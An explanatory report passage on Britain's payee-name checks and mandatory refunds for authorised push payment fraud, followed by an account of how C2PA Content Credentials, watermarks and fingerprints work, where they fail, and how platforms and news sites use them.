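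The European Union's equivalent, Verification of Payee, would give the same results for these two transfers, using the IBAN (the international account number). Under the Instant Payments Regulation of 2024, banks in the euro area have had to offer the check free of charge since 9 October 2025, before a customer authorises a euro transfer. Banks in other member states have until July 2027. A bank must refund the customer if money goes to the wrong account because it failed to carry out the check properly, but normally not if it gave a correct warning and the customer paid anyway. Companies can opt out when they submit payments in batches, which is convenient for payroll but can also remove the check from supplier payments, the target of forged invoices.

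A thief can get a match by telling Marta that J. Brown is the firm's accountant, or by opening an account for a company called Roofer Billing Ltd. The check does not help if the thief is the person Marta means to pay, such as the seller of a car that doesn't exist.

UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, reports in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that losses from these two kinds of fraud have moved in opposite directions. Scams that redirect a payment meant for someone else, including those that impersonate a bank or the police, cost victims about £220 million in 2020 and £139 million in 2025. Losses to fake sellers, fake investments, romance scams and advance-fee scams rose from about £200 million to £437 million. This pattern is consistent with name checks working, but the timing fits less well, because redirection losses first rose to £284 million in 2021, after the largest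 banks had begun using the check. UK Finance also partly credits public awareness campaigns for the later fall in bank and police impersonation.

### Making banks refund victims

A customer who pays despite a warning, or never gets one, may lose the money. In October 2024 Britain began requiring banks and other payment firms to refund much of that loss. The rule covers authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. Seers reported for Reuters in 2026 that Britain was still the only country to make such refunds mandatory.

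The sending bank normally has to refund the victim within five business days, and the receiving bank pays half. If Marta loses £4,100 and her bank applies the optional excess of £100, she gets £4,000 back and each bank bears £2,000. The rule has several limits:

- It covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, but not larger companies.
- Banks do not have to refund more than £85,000 per claim.
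- Victims have to claim within 13 months of the payment.
- A bank can refuse a customer who took too little care, for example by disregarding a warning. It can't use this exception, or the excess, if the customer's vulnerability made it materially harder for them to protect themselves.
- It excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a person's own accounts, and ordinary disputes with a seller.

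Many large banks already refunded victims under a voluntary code. In 2023 its members refunded 68% of their customers' losses, while firms outside it, excluding TSB, which had its own guarantee, refunded 17%. Receiving banks generally paid nothing, even though they held the accounts the criminals used.

### Losses before and after the rule

UK Finance's figures show losses rising since the rule began. Its half-year figures are reported in Credit Connect's *£629.3m stolen by fraudsters in 2025* (2025) and Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

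| Period | APP fraud losses | Cases | Share of losses returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £421m | 154,614 | 42% |
| 2023 | £460m | 232,427 | 62% |
| 2024 | £484m | 231,474 | 56% |
| 2025 | £576m | 248,070 | 61% |
| First half of 2025 | £258m | 110,747 | 62% |
| First half of 2026 | £316m | 138,345 | 65% |

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports a higher refund rate of 88% for the 18 months to March 2026. Its figure includes only claims that banks accepted as falling under the rule, while UK Finance also counts international payments and losses by larger companies.

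Frontier Economics estimated that consumers' losses to domestic scams fell by 21%, or £73 million a year, in the rule's first year compared with April to December 2023. The share of losses that banks refunded rose from 54% to 65%.

The two counts differ largely because they use different dates. Suppose someone pays into a fake investment fund in March 2024, discovers the fraud in September 2025 and gets a decision from the bank that autumn. UK Finance counts the loss in 2025. Frontier Economics assigns losses to the date of payment and leaves this one out of its comparison because the victim took more than six months to report it. In its response to the evaluation, UK Finance (2026) objected that this method under-reports investment and romance scams, which victims often discover late.

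Late discovery could explain much of the rise in investment losses, but it is a weaker explanation for other scams. Someone who pays a deposit on a holiday rental that doesn't exist usually finds out fairly soon. Yet losses to advance-fee scams, which include fake deposits, rose by 73% to £34 million in the first half of 2026. Frontier Economics' data end in September 2025, so some of the improvement may have faded since.

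### How much of the change came from the rule?

The rule applied to every bank at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Frontier Economics instead compares how much different firms improved. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming scam payments cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut them by at most 23%. Firms with the most fraud had the most to lose under the new rule, so this pattern suggests that the rule worked.

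Other explanations are possible. Firms with unusually high fraud in one period often improve in the next anyway. Confirmation of Payee also expanded in the month the refund rule took effect. Frontier Economics thinks Confirmation of Payee had most of its effect earlier, because the largest banks already used it. But the biggest falls in fraud were generally at firms that had not been refunding victims, and some of those firms may have adopted it late.

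Interviews provide better evidence that the rule changed what firms did. One firm outside the voluntary code said the prospect of paying refunds led its chief executive to review its fraud controls. It then added software to hold risky payments and monitor incoming money, and its losses were about half what it had forecast. The rule probably made banks work harder to stop fraud, but how much fraud this prevented is uncertain.

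### Carelessness, costs and displaced fraud

There is little sign so far that people take less care when they expect a refund. Banks have rejected about 3% of claims for lack of care, but this is weak evidence of caution because banks told Frontier Economics that the standard was hard to apply. One firm used it to reject more than a quarter of claims, while others never used it. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the rule, and people are unlikely to become careless because of a refund they haven't heard of. This could change as awareness grows.

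Smaller firms worry about the cost. Total refunds stayed about the same, because losses fell while banks refunded a larger share of them. But firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million more a year on prevention and administration. For most firms, the cost of refunds fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, though for one it rose by 2.6%. Some small firms may struggle with the cost, but before the rule their customers bore more of these losses.

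Criminals may also have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Frontier Economics estimates that consumers' losses through international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The consumer group Which? (2026) points to growth in international transfers and in transfers within the same bank, which the rule also doesn't cover. Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the rule began.

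Displacement of fraud to international payments could cancel most of the benefit. The £73 million fall in losses exceeds the added costs by £17 million to £29 million. If late-reported scams fell at the same rate, the net benefit would rise by £18 million. If the rule also caused the entire £39 million rise in international losses, the result, including that £18 million, would be between a net cost of £4 million and a net benefit of £8 million. Frontier Economics still considers a net benefit likely, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

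Banks object that they pay for frauds that begin elsewhere. In the first half of 2026, 58% of cases started on online platforms and 16% through phone networks, and each accounted for a third of losses. UK Finance wants technology and telecoms companies to contribute to the cost of preventing fraud. It represents the firms that currently pay, but its argument has merit because a platform that sells an advertisement to a scammer can keep the fee even if a bank later has to refund the victim.

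### What liability adds to a name check

Under the British rule, Marta's bank may lose £2,000, so it has a reason to hold the payment or telephone her. Without liability, it could show her a warning, let the payment go through and lose nothing. The receiving bank has a reason to check more closely who opens accounts and to freeze suspicious money. These incentives apply even when the name matches, so liability can also help against fake sellers.

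But splitting the loss weakens each bank's incentive. Suppose a receiving bank could buy software that would prevent £200,000 of refundable losses a year. If the bank bears none of the loss, it saves nothing by buying the software. If it bears half, it saves money at any price below £100,000 a year. At £150,000 a year, the software would still prevent more loss than it cost, but the bank would lose money by buying it alone. Even so, bearing half the loss gives the bank a much stronger incentive than phone carriers have to stop fraudulent calls.

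Larger companies have no right to a refund under the rule. In 2025, business accounts suffered 68% of British losses from redirected invoices. Victims of "CEO fraud", in which someone impersonates a senior executive to get a payment, got back 20% of what they lost. UK Finance recorded £5.6 million in CEO fraud losses that year, less than a third of what Arup lost in a week. Even in Britain, a company of Arup's size would have had to rely mainly on its own call-backs and approvals.

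## How Content Credentials and watermarks work, and how they fail

Most photographs have no record to check them against. Content Credentials, the signed provenance records of the C2PA standard, can supply one. The record is normally stored in the picture's file, where it is easy to lose. A watermark is a signal hidden in the picture itself, which lasts longer but holds much less information. Both can mislead people even when the cryptography works, usually because the signer recorded something false or the software that checks the record skips a step.

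### One photograph from camera to newspaper

Suppose Ana, a press photographer, takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports C2PA.

1. The camera writes assertions, which are statements about the picture. They may give the camera's model and the time, and state that the picture came from a sensor and not from an AI generator.
2. It computes a hash of the file and adds this to the assertions. The hash leaves out the space reserved for the record, because a record cannot contain a hash of itself.
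3. It signs the assertions with its secret key and attaches a certificate for the matching public key. The certificate has the same format as a website's, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).
4. If the camera is online, it can send the signature to a timestamp authority, which returns a signed statement of the time. This step is optional.
5. It stores all of this in the file as a block called a manifest.

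Ana then crops and brightens the picture in an editing program that also supports C2PA. The program keeps the camera's manifest and adds its own, which lists the original photo as an "ingredient".

| | Camera's manifest | Editing program's manifest |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Ana took the picture | Ana opened, cropped and brightened it |
| Earlier version | None | The camera's picture |
| What the hash covers | The original file | The edited file |
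| Whose key signs it | The camera's | The program's |

The newspaper's software can add a third manifest when it shrinks the picture for the website. Marta, who reads the story, can then check the picture with a validator. Young and colleagues write that a validator looks for a signed manifest, verifies the signature and checks that the signer has a valid certificate on a trust list. It also computes a hash of the file and compares it with the one in the manifest. If somebody has edited the picture to show deeper water since the newspaper signed it, the hashes differ.

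The validator can test only the latest version in this way. It can confirm that the camera's manifest is intact, but it can't recompute the camera's hash because it doesn't have Ana's original file. Marta therefore has to trust the editing program's statement that Ana only cropped and brightened the picture. Apple (2026) addresses this problem differently, with an optional mode on the iPhone 18 Pro. The sensor signs its data, and Apple's servers turn the data into an unalterable reference picture that viewers can compare with the edited one.

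A manifest can also be false from the start. An early version of the C2PA specification states that the standard should check only whether provenance data belong to the file, are correctly formed and are free from tampering, not whether they are "good" or "bad".

### When the manifest goes missing

C2PA acknowledges that its signatures reveal tampering but cannot stop anyone from removing the whole manifest. Most losses are probably accidental. OpenAI, which attaches manifests to its images, says that uploading, downloading, resizing, changing the format or taking a screenshot can remove them.

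A screenshot of Ana's picture is a new file with none of her manifests, so a validator has nothing to check and can't distinguish it from a picture that never had a manifest. Resizing can be more confusing. If ordinary software shrinks the picture but keeps the manifest, the hash no longer matches, and the validator reports a failure even though the picture still shows what Ana photographed.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

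Google's SynthID watermark changes an image in a pattern that people can't see but software can read, as heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?* explains. OpenAI now adds SynthID to its images too, because metadata are easily lost.

Meta's Pixel Seal, for example, hides a watermark of 256 bits (ones and zeros) in an image. Its detector tries to read the bits and counts how many are right. In an image without the watermark, each reading is in effect a coin toss, so about 128 match. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* tested Pixel Seal on 500 images and treated 192 or more matches (75%) as a detection. The chance of getting at least 192 heads in 256 coin tosses is less than one in a thousand trillion. Watermarked images matched on 99.9% of bits on average, and the lowest score after a simulated screenshot was 90.6%.

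False alarms should therefore be far rarer than with the AI-content detectors described earlier. But failing to find a watermark proves little, because many AI models don't add one and attackers can remove one. *Authenticated Contradictions* cites a competition-winning system that removed several kinds of watermark with little visible damage, and attacks that copy a watermark onto another image. According to the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, internet users have made tools that they claim remove SynthID.

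Anyone can check an image for SynthID by giving it to Google's Gemini. This is convenient for readers, but it also lets attackers check whether they have removed the watermark. Young and colleagues recommend that companies add safeguards, such as using several watermarks at once, before opening such tools to the public.

A watermark can also lead back to a lost manifest:

1. The company that makes the picture stores a copy of the manifest in an online database and hides its reference number in the picture.
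2. When a validator later receives the picture without a manifest, it reads the number and fetches the copy.
3. It compares the hash in that copy with the hash of the file it has received.

If the hashes match, the file is the one the company signed. If they don't, it is probably an altered copy of the signed picture, perhaps only resized.

Software can use a fingerprint to find the manifest without any hidden signal. Unlike an ordinary hash, a fingerprint stays the same when the picture changes slightly. Suppose software divides a picture into four squares with brightness levels of 200, 60, 180 and 40. The average is 120, so it writes 1 for each square above the average and 0 for each below it, which gives 1010. If Ana brightens every square by 10, the average also rises by 10, and the fingerprint is still 1010. Real fingerprints are much longer, but different pictures can still share one.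 Young and colleagues therefore consider fingerprints useful for investigators who can examine each match by hand, but too unreliable for labels shown to the public.

| | Manifest | Watermark | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the information is | In the file's metadata | In the picture | In a database |
| After a screenshot | Lost | Often readable | Often still matches |
| What a match shows | The file is the one the signer signed | The picture contains a known signal | The picture resembles a known one |
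| Main weakness | Easy to remove | Attackers can remove or copy it | Unrelated pictures can match |

The NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and its foreign partners (2025) call Content Credentials "Durable" when the manifest has both a watermark and a fingerprint as backup.

### Why text is harder

Young and colleagues point out that C2PA manifests work only for text in files that can hold metadata, such as PDFs and Office documents. If someone copies a paragraph from a PDF into an email, the copied text loses its manifest.

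Text can also be watermarked, but less reliably. One method secretly divides the vocabulary into two halves and makes the language model slightly favour one of them. If 60% of the words in a watermarked text come from the favoured half, compared with 50% in ordinary writing, a 500-word essay would contain 300 of them instead of 250. About one in 200,000 ordinary essays would have that many by chance. A watermarked 25-word text message would contain 15, but so would about one in five ordinary messages. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms for short messages but miss most of the watermarked ones.

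A short message is harder to watermark than an image because it has few words, and changing one can change the meaning. An image has millions of pixels that software can adjust without anyone noticing. Paraphrasing also removes many of the words that carry a text watermark, whether a person or another model does the rewriting. Young and colleagues conclude that all text watermarks are vulnerable to paraphrasing.

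### How a Nikon camera signed an AI image

Nikon added a beta version of C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in August 2025, mainly for media organisations and others who needed trustworthy pictures. About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera could sign a picture that included an image from a camera without C2PA. The photographer Adam Horshack had found the flaw, which involved the multiple-exposure mode.

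Horshack later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen, and the camera's sensor had never captured it. The signature was genuine because Horshack had not needed to steal or forge a key.

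Nikon suspended the service when it learned of the flaw, and later in September it told users that it would revoke the certificates it had issued. The suspension prevented Nikon from issuing new certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud. The revocation also meant that honest users could no longer use the credentials on their existing pictures as proof of provenance, as Nikon warned them.

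The revocation also had little effect on validators. C2PA's software could check whether a certificate had been revoked, but available tools did not do so by default and continued to accept Horshack's files. When he forced the check, the files failed. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) dates the revocation to November and reports that Adobe's Inspect tool still showed the pug's signature as valid more than six months later. Another validator, Verifieddit, showed it as invalid. Neither showed the user that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

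Chrome and Firefox reacted much faster in the eMudhra case, blocking the compromised certificates the same day. A few browser makers can protect most web users, but no comparable group controls how people check photographs. Nikon's fix depended on other organisations changing their software. Its signing service was still switched off in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

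### Wrong dates, false locations and expired credentials

Golaszewski and colleagues at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), the security firm Hacker Factor and the NSA published their analysis of C2PA in April 2026. They used formal methods, which check a protocol mathematically for any sequence of messages an attacker could exploit, and also tested real products. They described other failures besides the Nikon case.

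C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy. The specification permits only one kind of check, in which the validator queries an online service about a particular certificate. The query could reveal to the service who is examining which photographer's work. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that C2PA should let the validator download a list of all revoked certificates and search it privately, which the specification forbids. Their proposal seems better for both privacy and security, though somebody would have to keep the lists short enough to download.

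**Timestamps** are also weak. The camera's signature protects the picture, and the timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers back to the timestamp. Someone can therefore replace the timestamp without the validator detecting the change. An honest authority will certify only the current time, so the obvious danger is that an old picture appears to have been signed recently. Ana's flood picture could circulate during next year's flood with an apparently trustworthy new date. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend placing evidence of the time inside the signed assertions.

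Some parts of a file have no protection. The standard lets a camera exclude certain data from the hash so that the photographer can later delete a sensitive location without invalidating the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro excluded its GPS data from the hash. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one picture, and a certified validator displayed the false location without detecting the change. They suggest additional signatures that would let photographers remove data without letting others replace it.

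A valid record can also expire. An image from the Arizona Secretary of State's C2PA trial passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. This is a problem for election officials because federal law requires them to keep some records for 22 months. A website's certificate needs to be valid only when someone visits, and the owner can keep replacing it, but someone may need to verify a photograph's origin years after the camera's certificate has expired. A trusted timestamp can show that the camera signed the photograph before the expiry date, which is another reason to make timestamps secure.

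Different validators can reach different conclusions about the same file, even about whether it is AI-generated. C2PA certifies validators and other products, which Young and colleagues present as a way to make results more reliable. But Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification relied largely on companies' own reports and that nobody examined the products' functions or source code. Their account explains the inconsistent results better, though certification could become more useful if independent auditors tested the products.

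Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA fails all five security goals they consider essential. C2PA itself claims only two of these goals: that validators detect changes to the manifest and that they detect changes to the protected parts of the file. The other three are that validators agree with the signer about the timestamp, agree with each other, and detect any change to the file. A protocol fails a goal if an attacker can defeat it in some circumstances, even if it works in most. If a forger without access to a trusted key altered the flood in Ana's photo, a validator would still detect the change. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. A court or newsroom could reasonably treat a valid manifest as one piece of evidence and still ask the photographer for the original file.

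C2PA does not appear to have published a detailed reply. Google adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro, and C2PA adopted some in version 2.3 of its specification, released in January 2026. Version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of the researchers' remaining concerns.

### How a true label can discredit a real photograph

Microsoft co-founded C2PA, but its own researchers identified ways to misuse the system. Young and colleagues call attempts to make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real "reversal attacks".

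Suppose an official wants to discredit Ana's picture. He uses an AI tool to erase a small traffic sign, and the tool adds a manifest and a watermark that correctly indicate that AI was used. If a website then labels the picture only as "AI", many readers will conclude that there was no flood. Young and colleagues recommend that validators show where the edit occurred and, if possible, a small copy of the original. Marta could then see that the water was there before anyone used AI.

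The reverse attack replaces an AI image's record with one that lists a camera as the source and is signed with a stolen key. A validator can warn Marta only if someone has reported the theft and the validator's trust list is up to date. The Nikon case suggests this could take a long time.

Young and colleagues argue that manifests and watermarks should support each other. They considered 60 combinations of results from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint, assuming that a secure online service had created and signed the file. In 20 of these combinations, they had high confidence that the file was unchanged. All 20 required a valid manifest whose hash matched the file, so a watermark or fingerprint alone was not enough. The validator could find the manifest in the file or use the watermark to recover it.

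This standard is strict because if a social network recompresses an image, the hash will no longer match, even though the watermark may still lead to the right manifest. Young and colleagues would keep such results for investigators and show the public only high-confidence ones. Many viewers would then see no notice on an AI image even when software could read its watermark. According to heise online, a watermark has some value even if the manifest can't be recovered, because it alerts people that an image may be suspicious. But a bare warning would also appear on a real photograph with one small AI edit. A more specific message, such as "This image contains a watermark from an AI tool, which may have changed only part of it", would reduce that problem, though some readers would probably miss the second half.

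### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

Most validators don't compare a file's Content Credentials with its watermark. *Authenticated Contradictions* tested what happens when the two conflict. The researchers generated 500 images with AI, added watermarks and signed them with a manifest that described only a human edit. All 500 passed the manifest and watermark checks when each was run separately. The Content Credentials Verify website displayed one of the images as human-edited and did not mention AI. Its only warning was that the certificate's issuer was unrecognised, because the researchers had made their own certificate.

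The misleading manifest differed from an honest one mainly because its signer had omitted the field that identifies AI-generated media. C2PA's implementation guidance calls for a source type when content is newly created, but this manifest described the image as edited. Someone could produce the same contradiction without intending to deceive by making a small change to an AI image in an editing program.

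The researchers then wrote software that checks both signals and compares them. It correctly classified all 3,500 images in the experiment, including 2,000 with contradictory signals. The researchers had compressed, cropped or simulated a screenshot of some of those 2,000. The experiment tested one robust watermark under controlled conditions. If a weaker watermark disappeared, only the false manifest would remain, and the software would have nothing to compare it with.

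Comparing the manifest with the watermark takes little effort and seems clearly worthwhile, but a conflict does not show which signal is wrong. Someone could have copied an AI watermark onto Ana's genuine photograph, in which case the manifest would be right. As *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* suggests, a conflict is best treated as a reason to investigate.

### Cameras that work offline

Young and colleagues do not think a conventional offline camera can provide high-confidence provenance, since the owner of a device may be able to tamper with it. On most personal computers, the owner can change any program, including the one that writes manifests. Special hardware can stop the owner from copying the secret key, but it is much less effective at stopping an altered program from using the key. The result would be a false statement with a valid signature, as in the Nikon case.

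Phones are easier to secure because their operating systems can isolate the signing program and detect some kinds of tampering. Young and colleagues want cameras to sign inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the device that other software can't change. Since version 2.3 of the specification, certificates can also include a security level for the signing device. C2PA has not decided how validators should explain this level to viewers, and few people will know what it means.

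A secure online service can avoid many of these problems, but a photographer in a war zone may have no connection or may not want to use one. In Apple's design, the phone's sensor signs the data when Ana takes the picture, and Apple's servers process it. This should make it harder to insert an AI image between the sensor and the signature. However, InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the possibility of someone photographing an AI image on a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks whether the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat display, but this check works only for still images.

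### Risks to photographers and witnesses

A record that proves where a picture came from can also help a government find the person who took it. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) gives the example of a photographer documenting human rights abuses who wants viewers to know that she works for an agency such as AFP or Reuters, but not who she is. The agency may not want to be able to identify her either, in case a government forces it to reveal her name. The agency could have all its photographers sign with the same key, but if someone stole that key, it would have to revoke the certificate behind everyone's pictures.

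Removing the photographer's name may not be enough to hide who took a picture. McCollum (2026), in *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, describes a finding by Golaszewski and colleagues that even when each picture has its own certificate, details such as the editing program's version and the order of edits could link the pictures to one device. If the police learned that Ana had taken one of them, they might be able to connect her to the rest.

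People who check pictures also reveal information. McCollum reports that websites where users upload files for validation receive the picture, its full provenance record, the user's internet address and the time. Some tools check the file on the user's computer, but even these contacted a server every minute while in use, so the server's operator could tell when an investigator was working and for how long. A newsroom can avoid this by running a validator that works entirely offline, but the validator won't detect newly revoked certificates until its next update.

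The human rights organisation WITNESS warns in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* that provenance systems without proper safeguards could increase surveillance. One of its concerns, according to McCollum, is that long provenance histories reveal more about a person over time. McCollum suggests that expiring credentials may limit this, since old signatures stop validating. Expiry probably offers little protection, because police can still read a manifest's details after its signature expires.

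Apple's system avoids publishing a photographer's identity but requires trust in Apple. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026) describes a privacy notice in a test version of the software. According to the notice, authenticating a picture sends Apple's servers the raw image, the time of capture and identifiers unique to the sensor. Apple designed its servers to protect users' privacy, but the photographer's anonymity depends on those servers, as developers quoted by InfoQ pointed out. A photographer who can't accept that risk can leave the feature off and give the original file privately to an editor she trusts.

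## Who uses Content Credentials, and what viewers make of them

Even if Ana's camera signs her picture of the flooded street, Marta may never learn that it did. For her to find out, the editing program and the newspaper's website have to keep the manifest, her browser or app has to display it, and she has to understand it. At present, few cameras sign pictures, news websites publish hardly any pictures with manifests, and social networks label only some of the AI images that arrive with a mark. In experiments, viewers who were shown a picture's history became warier of fakes, but sometimes of honest pictures too.

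### Phones that sign every photo and phones that sign only AI edits

Leica and Nikon began adding C2PA support in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck*. Nikon's suspended service shows that a company can support the standard without its cameras producing signed pictures. PetaPixel asked every camera maker why progress was so slow. Many were waiting for news publishers to use the records, while publishers were waiting for more cameras to create them. Ozment and Schechter's model describes this problem, in which nobody gains much by going first.

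Phone makers could break the deadlock, because most people take their pictures with a phone. Samsung and Google made nearly opposite choices in 2025:

| What the owner does | Samsung Galaxy S25 | Google Pixel 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a photo and leaves it alone | No manifest | Manifest describing a camera photo |
| Edits the photo with AI | Manifest describing the AI edit | Manifest describing the photo and the AI edit |

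On the Galaxy, a manifest works as an AI label. A picture without one may be an untouched photograph, or an AI-edited one whose manifest somebody has removed. The owner of a genuine Galaxy photograph therefore has no manifest to show a doubter. A Pixel owner does have one, and so has a reason to keep it. PetaPixel called Samsung's approach "backward", which is fair if the aim is to defend real photographs. The label can still help a viewer who wants to know whether a friend's holiday picture has been retouched with AI, since the friend has little reason to hide it.

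In *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, Lynch and Hanna (2025) explain that Google wants to replace the division between "AI" and "not AI" with one between media that come with proof of how they were made and media that don't. The Pixel's camera app signs every JPEG photo, using a new key and certificate each time so that nobody can link two pictures by comparing keys. It also keeps its own protected clock, so it can timestamp pictures offline. Google Photos, the company's editing and storage app, adds a manifest to any picture edited with AI. After an ordinary edit, it adds one only if the picture already had one, so an old, unsigned photo remains unsigned after cropping.

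Apple chose a separate system, Apple Reference Image. Cult of Mac reported before the launch that it was apparently not based on C2PA. Apple says that standards such as C2PA help but remain vulnerable to compromise (Mendes, 2026, *Apple explains how the iPhone 18 Pro's new Reference Image camera mode works*). Photographers have to select Reference mode to use the system, as Gizmodo explains, so most iPhone pictures will have no Reference Image record. Apple has adopted Google's SynthID watermark in iOS 27 for pictures edited with AI (TechTrendsKE, 2026, *Apple Adopts SynthID to Label AI-Generated Photos in iOS 27*).

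Large AI companies had an easier task than camera makers because they run the software that makes the image and can mark every file. OpenAI and Google attach C2PA manifests. Meta's image generator instead uses a field in ordinary photo metadata that IPTC defined long before C2PA existed. Both methods mark a picture as AI-made with the same IPTC term, but software has to look for it in two places.

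### Fifteen signed pictures on the world's news sites

IPTC's monthly crawl gives the best view of what reaches news readers. *About Metawatch* (2026) explains that the software visits selected major publishers' sites, takes up to 20 recent articles from each and downloads the lead image. It skips smaller pictures further down the page, from which publishers may reasonably strip metadata to save bandwidth, so the sample should, if anything, overstate how often publishers keep metadata. It is not a random sample of the world's news, and some sites block the crawler. In November 2026 the crawler succeeded on 477 of 554 sites.

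Even the 15 manifests that the crawl found among 6,845 images in July 2026 overstate how many photographs carried proof of their origin. IPTC lists who signed them:

| Signer | Images |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 |
| IPTC | 4 |
| Adobe | 3 |
| Canva | 2 |

Four of the 15 manifests were on IPTC's own website. OpenAI had apparently signed most of the manifests on other sites (six of 11). No camera maker appears as a signer, though up to three pictures could contain a camera's manifest inside one that Adobe's software added later. Thirteen of the 15 manifests were valid. One had expired, and the other no longer matched its picture, which typically happens when a delivery network recompresses the file.

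The 0.54% found in November still amounts to only about 40 images, too few to say much about a trend.

Publishers have been losing other photo metadata for years, which may be a larger obstacle than the shortage of signing cameras. Photographers and agencies have long embedded credits and captions in their files, but in November only 9.9% of the images had any IPTC metadata, and IPTC found none on the pictures from 377 of the 477 publishers. If manifests survived equally rarely, about one picture in ten would reach readers with its manifest even if every camera and editing program signed. The true survival rate may be higher, since some of those pictures never had metadata to lose. The crawler checks only the published files, so it can't distinguish these pictures from ones whose metadata was removed.

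The long-term record is discouraging. In 2018 the company IMATAG found that 80% of editorial images had no embedded metadata, and IPTC's figure for September 2026 was 89.3%. IMATAG included smaller pictures, which should have made its figure the higher of the two.

Some publishers have fixed the problem, however. USA Today's images carried no credits in IMATAG's 2019 study, but by September 2026, 95% of sampled images did. A newspaper that keeps a photographer's credit probably has most of the process it needs to keep a manifest. But over four crawls in 2026, IPTC counted nine publishers that went from no metadata to some, and eighteen that went from some to none.

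### Two audits of labels on social networks

A social network whose software reads the manifest can show viewers a short label such as "AI-generated" instead of the whole manifest. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, has twice tested whether five networks do this.

In October 2025 Indicator reported on 516 posts containing AI images and videos, published over three weeks on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only the videos made with its own tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and told Indicator that labelling was a work in progress.

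For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same platforms. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC (2026) then worked out from the results which marks each platform's software seemed to read.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Everything from OpenAI and Google, but not Meta's images |
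| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's content, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | Everything from OpenAI, but not Meta's images |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's images |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some of Meta's images |

LinkedIn looked for C2PA manifests and ignored the older IPTC field, while Instagram apparently did the reverse. Pinterest looked for both, but its software could not interpret Google's manifests, which use a more complex form of the standard than OpenAI's. If each company's tools made about a third of the posts, recognising the output of two of the three companies would give the 67% that LinkedIn and Pinterest scored. On the same assumption, Meta's tools made about 35 of the Instagram images. Instagram labelled only 15 images in all, so it would have missed more than half of those made with its parent company's tools.

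The device used to upload a file also affected whether it got a label, perhaps because some phones or apps strip the manifest before upload. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of C2PA's leading advocates, told Indicator that many platforms use manifest data internally without displaying it.

Some of these failures look easy to fix. IPTC recommends that AI companies write both kinds of mark, which would have let Instagram and LinkedIn recognise much more without changing their own systems. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" but need the will to prioritise it. Keeping up with new versions of the standard takes ongoing work. C2PA released version 2.4 in April, but according to Google's help page, Google Photos supports versions 2.1 and 2.2 and cannot use manifests stored separately from the picture.

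The audits tested an easy case, because the tools came from companies that have promised to mark their output. Someone who wants to deceive can choose a generator that adds no mark. But the March figures may understate what some platforms do now; YouTube, for instance, began adding labels automatically in May.

*Digital Provenance*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, cites a June 2026 study by AI Identifiers in which only three of nine major platforms accepted signed files automatically. At the others, the files ran into size limits, moderation procedures or older publishing systems that strip metadata. The study tested whether platforms accepted signed files, not whether they labelled AI content, so its result can't be compared directly with Indicator's.

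### What viewers do with a picture's history

If every link works, Marta sees that someone combined two photographs to make a flood look deeper. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of disclosure in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* by showing 595 people in the United States and Britain social media posts with and without provenance information. The information often lowered trust in deceptive pictures and videos, particularly when it showed that someone had combined material from different sources. C2PA's designers had hoped for this result, and some of them, including Parsons, were among the researchers.

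The same experiment found that some participants stopped believing honest media when its provenance record was incomplete or invalid. They confused the reliability of the record with the reliability of the picture. On real websites, a record can fail for harmless reasons, as two of the 15 in IPTC's July crawl did. So a red "invalid" notice on Ana's photograph could hurt her more than no notice, even if the newspaper's only mistake was to shrink the file.

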